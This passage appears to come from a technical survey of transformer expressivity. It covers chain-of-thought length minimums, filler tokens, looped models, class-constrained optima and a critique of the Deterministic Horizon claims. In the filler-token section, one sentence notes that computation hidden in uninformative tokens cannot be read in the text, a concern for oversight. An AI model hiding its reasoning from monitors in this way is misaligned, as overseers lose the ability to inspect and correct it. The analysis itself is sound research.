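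Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, give a construction that tolerates both soft attention and rounding. They first build a hard-attention network that uses vectors with entries of −1, 0 or 1 and encodes positions in binary. The network uses binary search, one bit per layer, to find the last token that wrote to a given cell, so the correct attention score always exceeds the others by a clear margin. They then convert the network to soft attention and use extra feed-forward blocks to push slightly wrong entries back to −1, 0 or 1.

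To simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the transformer's depth and width have to grow with log *t*, and its number of parameters with (log *t*)<sup>3</sup>. The number of bits per value grows only with log log *t*, and by the paper's calculation bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens.

They also analyse summarised chains, in which the model occasionally writes a summary, discards everything before it and continues. If a Turing machine takes *t* steps but uses only *s* tape cells, a summarised chain still needs about *t* tokens in total, but at most about *s* of them have to be in the context at once. Network size then depends on log *s* instead of log *t*. A long search that uses little memory should therefore be much easier with summaries.

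Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by depth-first search, which tries a digit and backs up when it leads to a contradiction. Six layers were enough for chains with a summary after every 512 tokens. With plain chains of up to 16,384 tokens, six-layer networks failed on many puzzles, even at chain lengths well below the maximum seen in training. The log-precision results suggest fixing this with more bits per number, while Brösamle and Eckstein's own theory suggests a larger network. Moving from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem.

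A larger network with 12 layers learned to use summaries by training on puzzles whose plain chains had at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. Sudoku suits summaries unusually well because a hard puzzle needs no more memory than an easy one. Their theory also still overestimates what networks can do in some cases. Under it, a network of logarithmic depth can recognise any regular language without a chain, but Brösamle and Eckstein note that such tasks are hard to learn in practice.

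### Trained networks with and without a chain

A chain may help by giving the network more correct answers to learn from, rather than by adding serial computation. Li and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two effects. They trained some networks to give only the final answer and others to write every intermediate result and read it back. A third group had to predict the same intermediate results at the positions of the input tokens and could not read them back. These "hints" provide the extra correct answers without the extra passes through the network.

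Three of their four tasks probably have no fast parallel solution. One was multiplying permutations from S5. Another was repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, which cryptographers assume has no shortcut. The third was evaluating a circuit described in the prompt, which is as hard as any problem in PTIME. The fourth task, adding numbers modulo 7, is in TC0. All the networks had vectors of length 512 and eight attention heads, and they trained for up to a million steps on fresh examples.

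On S5, accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five. Networks with a chain solved all three serial tasks once their depth passed a small threshold, and a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On every serial task, networks did better with a chain than with hints, and the difference was largest in shallow networks. On addition, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths, but a chain worked better on long inputs. Li and colleagues counted a chain as correct only if the network predicted every token in it, which is a stricter standard than a correct final answer.

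The comparison with hints is good evidence that reading results back matters. It is weaker evidence for the boundary between TC0 and NC1, because Liu and colleagues had already trained networks of up to 16 layers to multiply 100 permutations from S5 without a chain. At lengths like these, a chain does computation that a deeper network could do in its extra layers.

### Filler tokens

A model can also generate uninformative filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers. Each dot adds a position where the network can compute something, but because the dots are identical, they carry no results from one pass to the next, so the network could process them all at once. Filler tokens therefore add width but not depth, and a transformer with polynomially many of them remains in TC0.

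Width can still be useful. Merrill and Sabharwal's log-depth network for graph connectivity needs *n*<sup>3</sup> filler tokens as working space. Pfau and co-authors argued in 2024 that filler tokens may allow extra computation within TC0. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* treats this as a potential problem for oversight, because nobody could read that computation in the text. The same paper proves that no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough to compute parity under unique hard attention, although an exponential number is. A chain that writes the parity so far after each bit needs only *n* tokens. In the paper's experiments with soft attention, networks given rows of dots much longer than the input did not learn parity on longer strings, while networks given informative chains did.

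### Loops and latent steps

A looped transformer feeds the vectors from its last layer back into its first and runs the same layers again. Coconut, a related method, appends the final vector to the input instead of choosing a token. Both add serial steps without reducing each result to one token. Xu and Sato (2026) compare these steps with the written steps of chain of thought in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*.

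Their answer depends on the shape of the computation. A chain evaluates a circuit gate by gate, so the number of tokens grows with the circuit's size. A loop can evaluate all the gates at one level together, so the number of loops grows only with the circuit's depth. Consider a balanced formula that combines 1,024 numbers in pairs until one is left. It has 1,023 operations but only ten levels:

| Resource | Amount needed for the formula |
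|---|---|
| Written tokens | About 1,023, one per operation |
| Loops or additional layers | About 10 rounds, one per level |
| Memory of a recurrent network | About 11 intermediate values, if each operation comes right after its two inputs |

The recurrent network needs so few values because it can combine two results as soon as it has both. These trade-offs depend on the computation. When each step depends on the one before, the computation's size equals its depth, and loops save nothing.

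Xu and Sato prove that, with log precision and width that may grow polynomially with *n*, on the order of log<sup>k</sup> *n* loops give exactly TC<sup>k</sup>, the class that allows threshold circuits with depth of that order. Writing the same number of tokens stays within TC<sup>k−1</sup>. With *k* = 1, log *n* loops are enough for the A<sub>5</sub> word problem, but log *n* tokens are not unless TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>.

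They then trained networks with different numbers of loops or tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Steps allowed | Product of 64 group elements | Connectivity in a graph of 32 points | Arithmetic | Edit distance between two strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
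| 8 tokens | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 tokens | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 tokens | 100 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 tokens | 100 | 100 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

The results for group products fit the theory well. Merging 64 elements in pairs takes six rounds, and accuracy rose from chance to 100% between four loops and six. The chain of thought needed somewhere between 17 and 32 tokens, so each pass must have handled at least two elements. The edit distance results fit less clearly, because 64 tokens did better than eight loops.

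A looped model can take fewer steps than a chain of thought and still do more computation. Six loops over 64 positions update at least 384 vectors, while a 32-token chain updates 32 after one pass over the prompt. Xu and Sato compare steps because they are interested in delay. A chain leaves much of a modern processor idle, so one loop takes about as long as generating one token.

Because the model samples written tokens at random, a chain can carry out a randomised algorithm, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula has by testing random candidates. Loops lack this advantage because they are deterministic until the model outputs a token. Xu and Sato prove that chains of polynomial length can approximate some counts that no polynomial number of loops can, under the unproved assumption that randomised approximation is more powerful than deterministic approximation for such problems.

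### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write many short chains and take a majority vote instead of writing a longer chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) compares the two approaches on a graph with two separate parts, where the model has to say which of two target points is in the same part as a starting point.

A single chain of polynomial length can solve this by searching the graph. If each chain has constant length instead, a TC0 circuit can run polynomially many of them in parallel and count the votes with a majority gate, so the whole procedure stays in TC0. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that the procedure's accuracy is at most one half plus a vanishing amount, provided TC0 does not contain all of L.

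For chains of intermediate length, they rely on a simplified model in which each step reveals only the neighbours of one point. Their test graphs are rows of junctions. At each junction, a short path and a longer one lead forward, and another path is a dead end. Since all the paths look alike at first, a chain that is only long enough for the shortest route has to guess correctly at every junction. A random search takes that route with probability

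$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{d-1}}$$

where *d* is the number of stages. For five stages this is 1 in 768, so even a 50% chance of one success takes about 530 attempts, and every additional stage multiplies that number by four.

Small four-layer transformers behaved much as predicted. On five-stage graphs, networks trained to write the shortest route found a valid path in 0.0% of cases, and those trained on a direct but not necessarily shortest path found one in 11%. Networks trained on a full search, including its wrong turns, always found one. Three open-weight language models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy rose clearly above chance only at roughly a thousand tokens per chain, and voting barely helped with shorter chains.

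Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of a network trained on direct paths in three-stage graphs. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly retrained the network on the chains it generated that reached a target. After four rounds, the share of valid chains had risen from 21% to 92%. The network was learning to backtrack, which none of its original training examples showed.

This advantage of long chains has limits. Once chains were long enough to succeed fairly often, drawing extra samples sometimes took less compute than lengthening the chains to raise accuracy further. The simplified model is also a plausible abstraction that nobody has derived from the transformer's architecture.

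### How short a chain can be

"Chain of thought helps" is a weak prediction because it would hold even if chains added no serial steps and only gave the network more working space or put useful text in its context. A minimum chain length is a sharper prediction because it specifies how the token budget must grow with the input and on which tasks a fixed budget will eventually fail. It also distinguishes between tasks with inputs of the same size. A method that solves the task reliably with a shorter chain would refute it.

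General complexity theory gives few useful minimums for the length of a chain of thought. An ordinary computer can reproduce a forward pass over *n* tokens in about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, so a problem that takes *t*(*n*) steps needs a chain of at least about *t*(*n*)/*n*<sup>2</sup> tokens. For most concrete problems in PTIME, nobody has proved a lower bound on *t*(*n*) high enough to make this minimum informative.

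The paper on hard-attention chains by Amiri and co-authors, mentioned above, obtained stronger results by extending Hahn's method of fixing input bits. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the bits can leave each vector dependent on at most *c* of the remaining bits. When the network writes a chain token, its *H* heads in each of *L* layers read at most *HL* positions. Fixing about *cHL* more bits therefore determines that token, and fixing about *cHLT* determines a chain of *T* tokens along with the answer. If *T* grows more slowly than the input length *n*, most of the input is still free. But the parity of a string is undetermined until every bit is fixed, so a chain that computes parity must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

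The same argument gives minimums for other tasks, which Amiri and co-authors compare with explicit chains:

| Task | Minimum length, up to a constant | Best chain they give |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *n* bits | *n* | *n*, the parity after each bit |
| Middle digit of the product of two *n*-digit binary numbers | *n* | *n* log *n*, by a fast Fourier transform |
| Median of *n* numbers | *n* | *n*/2, the lower half in order |
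| Reachability in a directed graph with *E* edges and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V*, by breadth-first search |

A hard-attention transformer can recognise a regular language without a chain of thought if the language is in AC0. For every other regular language, it needs a chain whose length is proportional to the input's. For example, it can check for two 1s in a row without a chain, but it needs a chain of linear length for parity and the A5 word problem.

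To test how far a chain can shrink, Amiri and co-authors trained networks on the parity of up to 500 bits and kept only every *k*th intermediate result. The networks succeeded across input lengths as long as *k* was at most about three. For the median, the full chain always worked, but leaving out every other number caused some failures. Small networks using the Fourier chain multiplied binary numbers of 8 to 16 digits with at least 99.8% accuracy. Without a chain, they did worst on the middle digits, as the theory predicts. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, on parity, multiplication and the median, and found that the chains leading to correct answers grew at least linearly with input length. For multiplication, R1 used the school method, whose length grows with *n*<sup>2</sup>.

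These minimums apply to the worst input of each length and to unique hard attention. For soft attention, the minimum for parity is zero, because Chiang and Cholak's network, whose weights are set by hand, needs no chain. The results are relevant to trained models only if the solutions that training finds are limited in similar ways. Amiri and co-authors make this plausible by showing that all four tasks have high average sensitivity and are therefore hard to learn in one pass. They leave open whether some soft-attention network could learn to solve the tasks with a sublinear chain.

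### When little information can cross the text

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, start from a different restriction. They cut the text at an arbitrary point and limit the information a forward pass gets about the part before the cut. The pass receives an *a*-bit summary of that part, computed without access to the text after the cut. It can also look up *b* individual tokens from before the cut, and the choice of tokens can depend on the text after it. A problem is easy in this model if constant values of *a* and *b* are enough to solve it wherever the cut falls.

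To show that majority is hard, Tomlinson and colleagues set some of the bits before the cut as decoys, so that all *b* lookups go to them, and vary the number of 1s among the rest. With more than 2<sup>a</sup> different counts, two of them must produce the same summary. Some continuation of the text gives a majority of 1s with one count but not with the other, yet the pass gives the same answer for both. With a chain, the two inputs must also produce the same token at every step. This takes more decoy bits as the chain gets longer, but the input has room for them unless the chain's length is at least proportional to *n*.

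Tomlinson and colleagues prove linear minimums of this kind for three tasks: majority, reachability in a directed graph, and finding two numbers in a list that sum to a target modulo *m*. Not every hard task needs so many tokens. Following *k* pointers through a list of *n* entries is hard in one pass if *k* grows with *n*, but a chain of *k* tokens is enough. Ten hops take ten tokens whether the list has 100 entries or 100,000, so a theory that predicted chain length from input length alone would be wrong for this task.

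Their original model has a loophole because it doesn't limit how the summary is computed. A chain could copy out the whole input, so that any cut in the text would leave a complete copy on one side. The model could then solve any problem, even an undecidable one. For their positive results, they close this loophole by requiring that the summary be computable under the same restrictions. The lower bounds hold with or without this requirement.

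The two theories give different results for parity. Under Tomlinson and colleagues' restriction, parity is easy because one bit is enough to convey the parity of the text before the cut. Under hard attention, it requires a chain of thought that grows linearly with input length. The long record of failures to train transformers on parity fits the hard attention and sensitivity accounts better. Tomlinson and colleagues' result implies only that communication is not the obstacle.

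### Measured token use

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a since-replaced OpenAI model from December 2025, on their three hard tasks, with 500 problems at each input size from *n* = 5 to *n* = 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as *n* grew. At every other reasoning setting, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to *n*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens than GPT-5.2, between 8,000 and 9,000 at *n* = 101 for both majority and the matching task, but its accuracy on majority dropped to about 75%.

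To check whether token use rises with input size simply because models write more about longer prompts, Tomlinson and colleagues compared the hard tasks with three that are easy in the theory. When GPT-5.2 looked for the largest number in a list or checked whether two strings were equal, its token use levelled off and its accuracy stayed high. Its token use grew when it looked for the rightmost even number, but stayed much lower than on the hard tasks. They suggest that the model was compensating for difficulty in tracking position.

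They also limited the chain directly by switching off internal reasoning and asking GPT-5.2 to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On reachability and matching, 50 or 100 words improved accuracy only partly, and accuracy fell as inputs grew. With 200 words, accuracy was close to perfect even at *n* = 101. The model's ordinary reasoning was therefore much longer than necessary, so its usual token count is a poor estimate of the minimum. On majority, the test failed because GPT-5.2 often refused to count bit by bit or jumped straight to a wrong total.

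The failures under a small budget are consistent with a linear minimum, but the theorem does not determine where they should begin because it allows any constant of proportionality. The constant depends on how much information a pass can carry. For majority at *n* = 101, the text before the cut contains at most 100 ones, so seven bits are enough to convey the count. A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B can deliver about 66,000 bits to a position. If limited communication explains why GPT-5.2 fails at majority without reasoning, the usable capacity must be thousands of times smaller than the architecture allows. Small transformers easily learn to compute majority in one pass, so GPT-5.2's failure more likely comes from what it learned than from what a network of its kind can express.

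## From a complexity class to a constrained optimum

To decide whether a failure such as GPT-5.2's on majority comes from the architecture, we need to know how well the best network with that architecture would do. We therefore compare the model with the class-constrained optimum, the function with the lowest expected loss in a given expressivity class. This optimum corresponds to the best program in Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality.

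### What an analyst has to fix

Suppose the inputs are strings of length *n* from a distribution $D_n$, and *y(x)* is the correct answer for the string *x*. For a loss function ℓ, the optimum is

$$f^{*}_n = \operatorname{argmin}_{f \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}\left[\ell(f(x), y(x))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{C}_n(d,s)$ contains the functions computed by circuits with a depth of at most *d* and at most *n*<sup>s</sup> gates of the permitted kinds. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, limit circuits in the same way, but look for the highest accuracy instead of the lowest loss.

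The constants *d* and *s* are easy to overlook because the definitions of AC0 and TC0 only require that some such constants exist. At any single length *n*, a table with 2<sup>n</sup> rows can compute any given function, so without limits on depth and size the optimum is the correct answer. With both limits, there are finitely many circuits, so at least one is the best. The class as a whole may have no best member, since a larger *s* may always lower the loss further.

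An analyst therefore has to fix five things, and for parity each of them can change the prediction:

| Choice | Its effect on the prediction for parity |
|---|---|
| Loss | A soft-attention network can classify every string correctly while its log loss approaches 1 bit |
| Input distribution | AC0 circuits barely beat chance on long random strings but make no errors on strings with at most ten 1s |
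| Class | The lowest log loss is about 1 bit for AC0 and zero for TC0 |
| Input length | A table of 1,024 rows is enough for ten bits |
| Depth and size | Three levels of AND and OR gates can handle 100 bits with about *n*<sup>2</sup> gates |

The last row may be surprising, as parity is the standard example of a function outside AC0. To compute the parity of 100 bits, split the string into ten blocks of ten. The parity of one block takes 512 OR gates, each of which rules out one arrangement of the bits with the wrong parity. The circuit also needs the opposite answer for each block, which takes another 512. A further 512 AND gates and one OR gate combine the ten blocks. That makes 10,753 gates, not counting NOT gates. The same design for longer strings gives:

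| Bits | Gates in three levels | As a power of *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10<sup>4</sup> | *n*<sup>2.0</sup> |
| 1,000 | 8.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | *n*<sup>3.6</sup> |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>32</sup> | *n*<sup>8.0</sup> |

Parity is outside AC0, so if the number of gates in a constant-depth circuit is written as a power of the input length *n*, the exponent has to keep rising as *n* grows. But three levels and *n*<sup>4</sup> gates are enough to compute parity on 1,000 bits, so an analyst who allows a circuit of that size must predict perfect accuracy at that length.

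### Parity with log loss

Now let the strings be uniformly random and much longer. Johan Håstad proved in 2014 that a circuit of depth *d* with *S* AND, OR and NOT gates agrees with parity on at most a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2^{-c\,n/(\log S)^{d-1}}$$

of all strings, where *c* is a positive constant for each depth. Call the amount above one half ε. If *S* is polynomial in *n*, then ε shrinks faster than any power of 1/*n*. A predictor that always gives its guess a probability of 1/2 + ε has an expected log loss of about 1 − 2.9ε<sup>2</sup> bits, which is 0.9997 bits for ε = 0.01.

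A predictor could try to do better by being confident on some strings and hesitant on others. This hardly helps. Comparing the predicted probability of "odd" with a threshold takes only a few more levels of AND, OR and NOT gates, so every threshold yields another AC0 circuit that guesses the parity, and Håstad's bound applies to it too. High probabilities must therefore be almost equally common for odd and even strings. If δ is the smallest probability that the predictor can give to either answer, and ε now refers to these slightly deeper circuits, it follows that

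$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon \log_2 \frac{1}{\delta}$$

With ε = 10<sup>−6</sup> and δ = 2<sup>−16</sup>, the loss is at least 0.99998 bits. Assigning probability one half to both answers on every string gives a loss of exactly 1 bit, so the best predictor in AC0 can improve on this by at most 0.00002 bits.

The lowest loss in TC0 is zero, because a threshold circuit can count the 1s. A softmax network never assigns an answer a probability of exactly 1, but Chiang and Cholak's construction gets as close as desired at any given length. An analyst therefore predicts a loss of about 1 bit on long strings if they model a transformer with unique hard attention, but almost zero if they model the same transformer with soft attention and log precision.

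### Exclusions, numbers and patterns of errors

Predictions from an expressivity class differ in strength. The weakest is that no fixed network solves the task at every length. A stronger prediction gives a numerical bound, either a minimum loss or a maximum accuracy. The strongest specifies which inputs the network will get wrong and what answers it will give for them.

A proof that a task lies outside a class shows only that every circuit family in the class makes an error on some string, and one error among 2<sup>100</sup> strings would never appear in an experiment. Suppose we add a reset instruction, which returns the cups to the order ABCDE, to the five-cup task. Each instruction is a reset with probability one half, and otherwise it is *r* or *t*. Lists without a reset are ordinary A5 word problems, so if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth is right on every list. But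 a circuit that reads only the last 20 instructions is right whenever they include a reset, so it errs on fewer than one list in a million, however long the lists are.

He and colleagues make the same point more generally, showing that a shallow circuit can solve a problem on all but a vanishing share of inputs even when the problem is hard in the worst case. Quantifying the limit on performance therefore requires an average-case result, like Håstad's for parity.

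To predict a pattern of errors, an analyst also has to know which function is optimal, and several may tie. Any function that ignores at least one bit of the string agrees with parity exactly half the time, so "always odd" and "copy the first bit" are equally accurate, although they fail on different strings. Log loss breaks this tie because, among predictors that ignore at least one bit, only the one that always outputs 50% has a loss as low as 1 bit. Functions that differ only on strings that never occur still tie. Some circuits may also do better than chance by an amount far too small for training or an experiment to detect.

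For a task inside the complexity class, the constrained optimum is the correct answer, just as it would be with unlimited computation. In the letter-shifting cipher that McCoy and colleagues gave to GPT-4, each letter of the message depends on one letter of the input, so the task is in AC0. A limit to AC0 or TC0 therefore can't explain why GPT-4 decoded likely sentences more often than unlikely ones. Majority, sorting and multiplication are all in TC0, so a limit to TC0 can't explain errors on them either. A tighter limit on width or depth might, but an analyst would have to derive it separately.

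### Finite models and bounded inputs

A more basic objection applies even to tasks outside the class. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that an actual model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, such as 256,000 tokens. Every task with inputs of bounded length is in AC0, because a single circuit can store the answer to every possible input. Strictly speaking, then, every task a language model can be given is in AC0.

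The objection is correct about the classes, but the model cannot store the table that the objection relies on. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, or roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits if each takes 16. That is enough to store a one-bit answer for every 36-bit string, but not for every 37-bit string. For longer strings, the network has to exploit some regularity in the task. A circuit class describes which regularities a shallow computation can exploit as inputs grow.

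### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists have had much the same dispute about people. Psychologists often describe a mental capacity as a function from inputs to outputs, and the available data usually fit several such functions. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) discusses narrowing the choice by requiring that human cognitive capacities be computationally tractable, since minds have limited resources. The common version, called the P-Cognition thesis, defines tractable as computable in polynomial time.

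One objection to this thesis is that all real computers and brains have limited resources, so they are no more powerful than finite-state machines and growth rates don't apply to them. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, reply that a hardness result should be read as an upper bound on the size of the problems that a finite system can solve comfortably. That size depends on the problem and on the details of the hardness proof. This reading is reasonable, but the proof gives an actual size only if someone works out its constants.

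Polynomial time can also be too strict. People may solve a problem that is hard in general because some feature of it is always small in practice. Van Rooij therefore proposes fixed-parameter tractability, which allows running times of the form

$$f(\kappa) \cdot n^{c}$$

where κ is the small feature, *f* can grow very quickly and *c* is a constant. For a running time of 2<sup>κ</sup>*n*, an input of size 1,000 with κ = 10 takes about a million steps, whereas 2<sup>1000</sup> steps would be impossible. Besold and Robere want to impose the same requirement on models in artificial intelligence. They point out that replacing logic with Bayesian inference does not avoid the problem, because finding the most probable explanation of some observations is NP-hard, even approximately. A polynomial-time method for it would imply P = NP.

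Human data give these theses mixed support. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. It also reports a case of social reasoning in which the difficulty people experience does not follow computational complexity. The fixed-parameter version has a weakness as a test, because a researcher can look for a suitable κ after seeing that people succeed.

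*Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a rational model has to be tractable even if it claims only that people behave as if they carried out its calculations. Some defenders of rational models call intractability a pseudoproblem because the models make only this weaker claim. But if behaviour matches a function on every input, then whatever produces the behaviour computes that function, by whatever method. The same reasoning applies to transformers. An analyst can describe a network as behaving like an ideal reasoner without claiming that it reasons that way, but the network still has to be able to compute the input–output function.

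Resource-rational analysis makes cognition tractable by assuming that people already have a good heuristic, which evolution must have found. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this moves the intractability to the evolutionary process. For a transformer, training has to find the heuristic, and the failures on parity suggest how hard that can be.

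### Applying asymptotic limits to finite models

One reply to the finite-size objection is to test the growth rate directly, as Merrill and Sabharwal did when they found that the depth needed for A5 grew with the logarithm of the list's length. The argument then doesn't depend on any single network's failure. The explanation would have been seriously weakened if the longest solvable list had stopped growing with depth, or if a six-layer network had kept working as the lists grew.

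Another reply is to use bounds with explicit constants, such as the one by Peng and colleagues on composition in a single layer. A simple count gives a bound of this kind for a complete model. A network whose weights take *P* bits can compute at most 2<sup>P</sup> different functions. Suppose someone labels each of *N* possible inputs 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. For nearly all such labellings, no setting of the weights gives an accuracy noticeably above the value *a* > 1/2 that satisfies

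$$1 - H(a) = \frac{P}{N}$$

where *H(a)* is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. For Llama 3.1 8B and all strings of 40 bits, *P*/*N* is about 0.12, which caps accuracy at about 70%. This is a number in the sense defined above, and it needs no unproved conjecture. But it applies only to arbitrary labels, which a network has to memorise. For a task with a simple rule, such as parity, it gives no limit at all.

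Average-case limits are a third option, and they do apply to tasks with rules. He and colleagues define a ceiling on accuracy for a given input distribution. For some tasks, theorists have proved that this ceiling approaches the accuracy of guessing, but only for sufficiently long inputs, and how long depends on *d* and *s*. An experimenter therefore has to look for accuracy falling towards the ceiling as inputs get longer, rather than for a failure at one chosen length.

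### Expressivity and capacity

Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, usefully distinguishes expressivity results, which describe what an architecture can represent with some setting of its weights, from capacity results, which describe what networks of a given depth and width achieve and rest partly on measurement. Guo classes the Deterministic Horizon as a capacity result. The horizon is the number of reasoning steps beyond which accuracy is supposed to collapse, between 19 and 31 for the twelve models in the thesis.

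The thesis nevertheless makes a much stronger claim, that architecture alone sets this limit and no amount of training moves it. Guo fits the measured horizons with

$$d^{*} \approx 2.74 \,\ln L \,\sqrt{\ln d}$$

where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the length of the vectors. For Llama-2 7B, with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, this gives 27 steps. The constant 2.74 comes from the measurements, as does the dependence on ln *L*. The theorem itself gives only an upper bound that grows in proportion to *L*.

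The derivation of that bound has serious problems. Guo defines effective depth as the number of chain tokens multiplied by the number of layers. A horizon of 27 for a 32-layer model would then correspond to less than one token. For nine of the twelve models, the measured horizon is smaller than the number of layers on every task. The experiments counted digits, proof steps and grid moves, so they measured a different quantity from the theorem's.

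The proof also omits a factor of *d*, which is 4,096 for Llama-2 7B. It starts from the capacity of the vector at one position, which is *d* numbers of about log *n* bits each, and divides this by about log *d* bits per step. The result should be about *d* log *n* / log *d*, but the proof gives log *n*. With the missing factor restored, the bound grows almost in proportion to the width and does not suggest a limit near 27. Besides, a network doing a step-by-step task needs only the current state, which a chain of thought keeps in the text, so it does not have to hold its whole history in one vector.

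The claim about training conflicts with what networks can express and with what they have learned. Guo allows fine-tuning to change every weight, with unlimited data, so a limit that survives this would have to hold for practically every setting of the weights, which would make it an expressivity result. Yet a network that writes the order of the cups after each instruction can handle lists of any length. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to do this kind of task with a chain, and the networks were perfectly accurate on lists of 8 to 128 elements, whereas Guo's formula gives about 11 steps for four layers, even at the width of Llama-2 7B. Brösamle and Eckstein's 12-layer network solved Sudoku puzzles with chains of more than a million tokens.

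A conference paper on the same subject is more careful. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, estimate that one attention layer of a large model can read about 18,425 bits, while the order of 16 objects takes only 44. They conclude that total capacity is not what limits the models. Instead they propose that each step is a little more error-prone than the last, because attention spreads out as the chain grows. The probability of *m* correct steps in a row is then at most

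$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the initial error rate and γ/*L*<sub>eff</sub> is its increase per step. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they estimate an initial rate of 2% and an increase of 0.1 percentage points per step. The bound falls to 50% at about 22 steps, and to 95% at between two and three.

Guo and colleagues estimated these rates from the same accuracy curve that the formula is meant to explain, so the horizon summarises the curve rather than predicting it. A horizon between 19 and 31 steps is also unremarkable, because a constant error rate between 2.2% and 3.6% per step would bring accuracy down to 50% in that range. A rate of 0.1% would move the horizon to almost 700 steps. They also find that a growing error rate fits GPT-4o's results better than a constant one, which is evidence for part of their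 account. But the link to attention is only a correlation, and attention spread and errors both increase with depth anyway.

The evidence that architecture sets the horizon is thin. In the paper, the horizon of four open-weight models grows with the square root of their width, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a formula based on the number of parameters fits equally well. When they fine-tuned one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 worked solutions, its accuracy on the harder puzzles rose by 0.9 percentage points. They say that separating a limit of capacity from a shortage of data would require larger models and more examples. A limit set by layers and width alone would also not change with the task, but Qwen-2.5 7B has a horizon of 25 to 27 steps in the thesis and 19 in the paper, which used different tasks.

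The main task in the paper shows why capacity and expressivity need separate treatment. A model has to turn one ordering of up to 16 objects into another by swapping neighbours. It can do this by repeatedly finding two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target and swapping them. An AC0 circuit can find such a pair, so a transformer with a long enough chain can express a perfect solution. The class-constrained optimum is therefore 100% accuracy. GPT-4o fell short of this optimum, and its accuracy dropped from 78% on puzzles that need 10 swaps to 34% on those that need 30.

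An analyst could still treat the error rate per step as a constraint and ask what strategy would be best for a model with that error rate, including how often it should check its work. Experimenters would have to measure the rate separately from the long puzzles. They could give the model single swaps at different points in a prepared chain, then use the formula to predict its accuracy on complete puzzles.

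## Bayesian prediction under architectural limits

The cup and swapping tasks each have one correct answer. In most prediction tasks, the best answer is a probability, because the next symbol depends on something the predictor cannot observe. An optimal predictor keeps a probability distribution over the possible hidden causes and updates it after every symbol, starting from the previous result. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and has only a fixed number of layers in which to perform consecutive steps. How much this limit hurts prediction depends on how long old evidence stays relevant.

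### The Bayesian filter and how fast it forgets

The standard model of such a source is a hidden Markov model. It is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For each symbol *z*, let *T*<sup>(z)</sup> be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of emitting *z* and moving to state *j*, starting from state *i*. The belief η is a row of numbers, one probability for each hidden state. After the symbol *z*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

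$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of *z*. This procedure is the Bayesian filter. The belief contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, but computing it in the obvious way takes one update per symbol.

Suppose a machine is in state A or state B and switches with probability 0.1 after every symbol. In state A it prints *a* 80% of the time and *b* otherwise, and in state B these probabilities are reversed. One observer has read the whole output, while another started from even odds and has read only the last 20 symbols. Each symbol multiplies both observers' odds by the same factor, so it leaves the gap between their log-odds unchanged. The possible switch then moves both observers towards even odds, which shrinks the gap to at most 0.8 of its size. After 20 symbols,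 at most 1.2% of the gap remains. The first observer's odds were at most 9 to 1 for either state when the window began, so the probabilities the two observers now assign to each state differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Ignoring everything before the window raises the second observer's log loss by less than 0.0002 bits per symbol.

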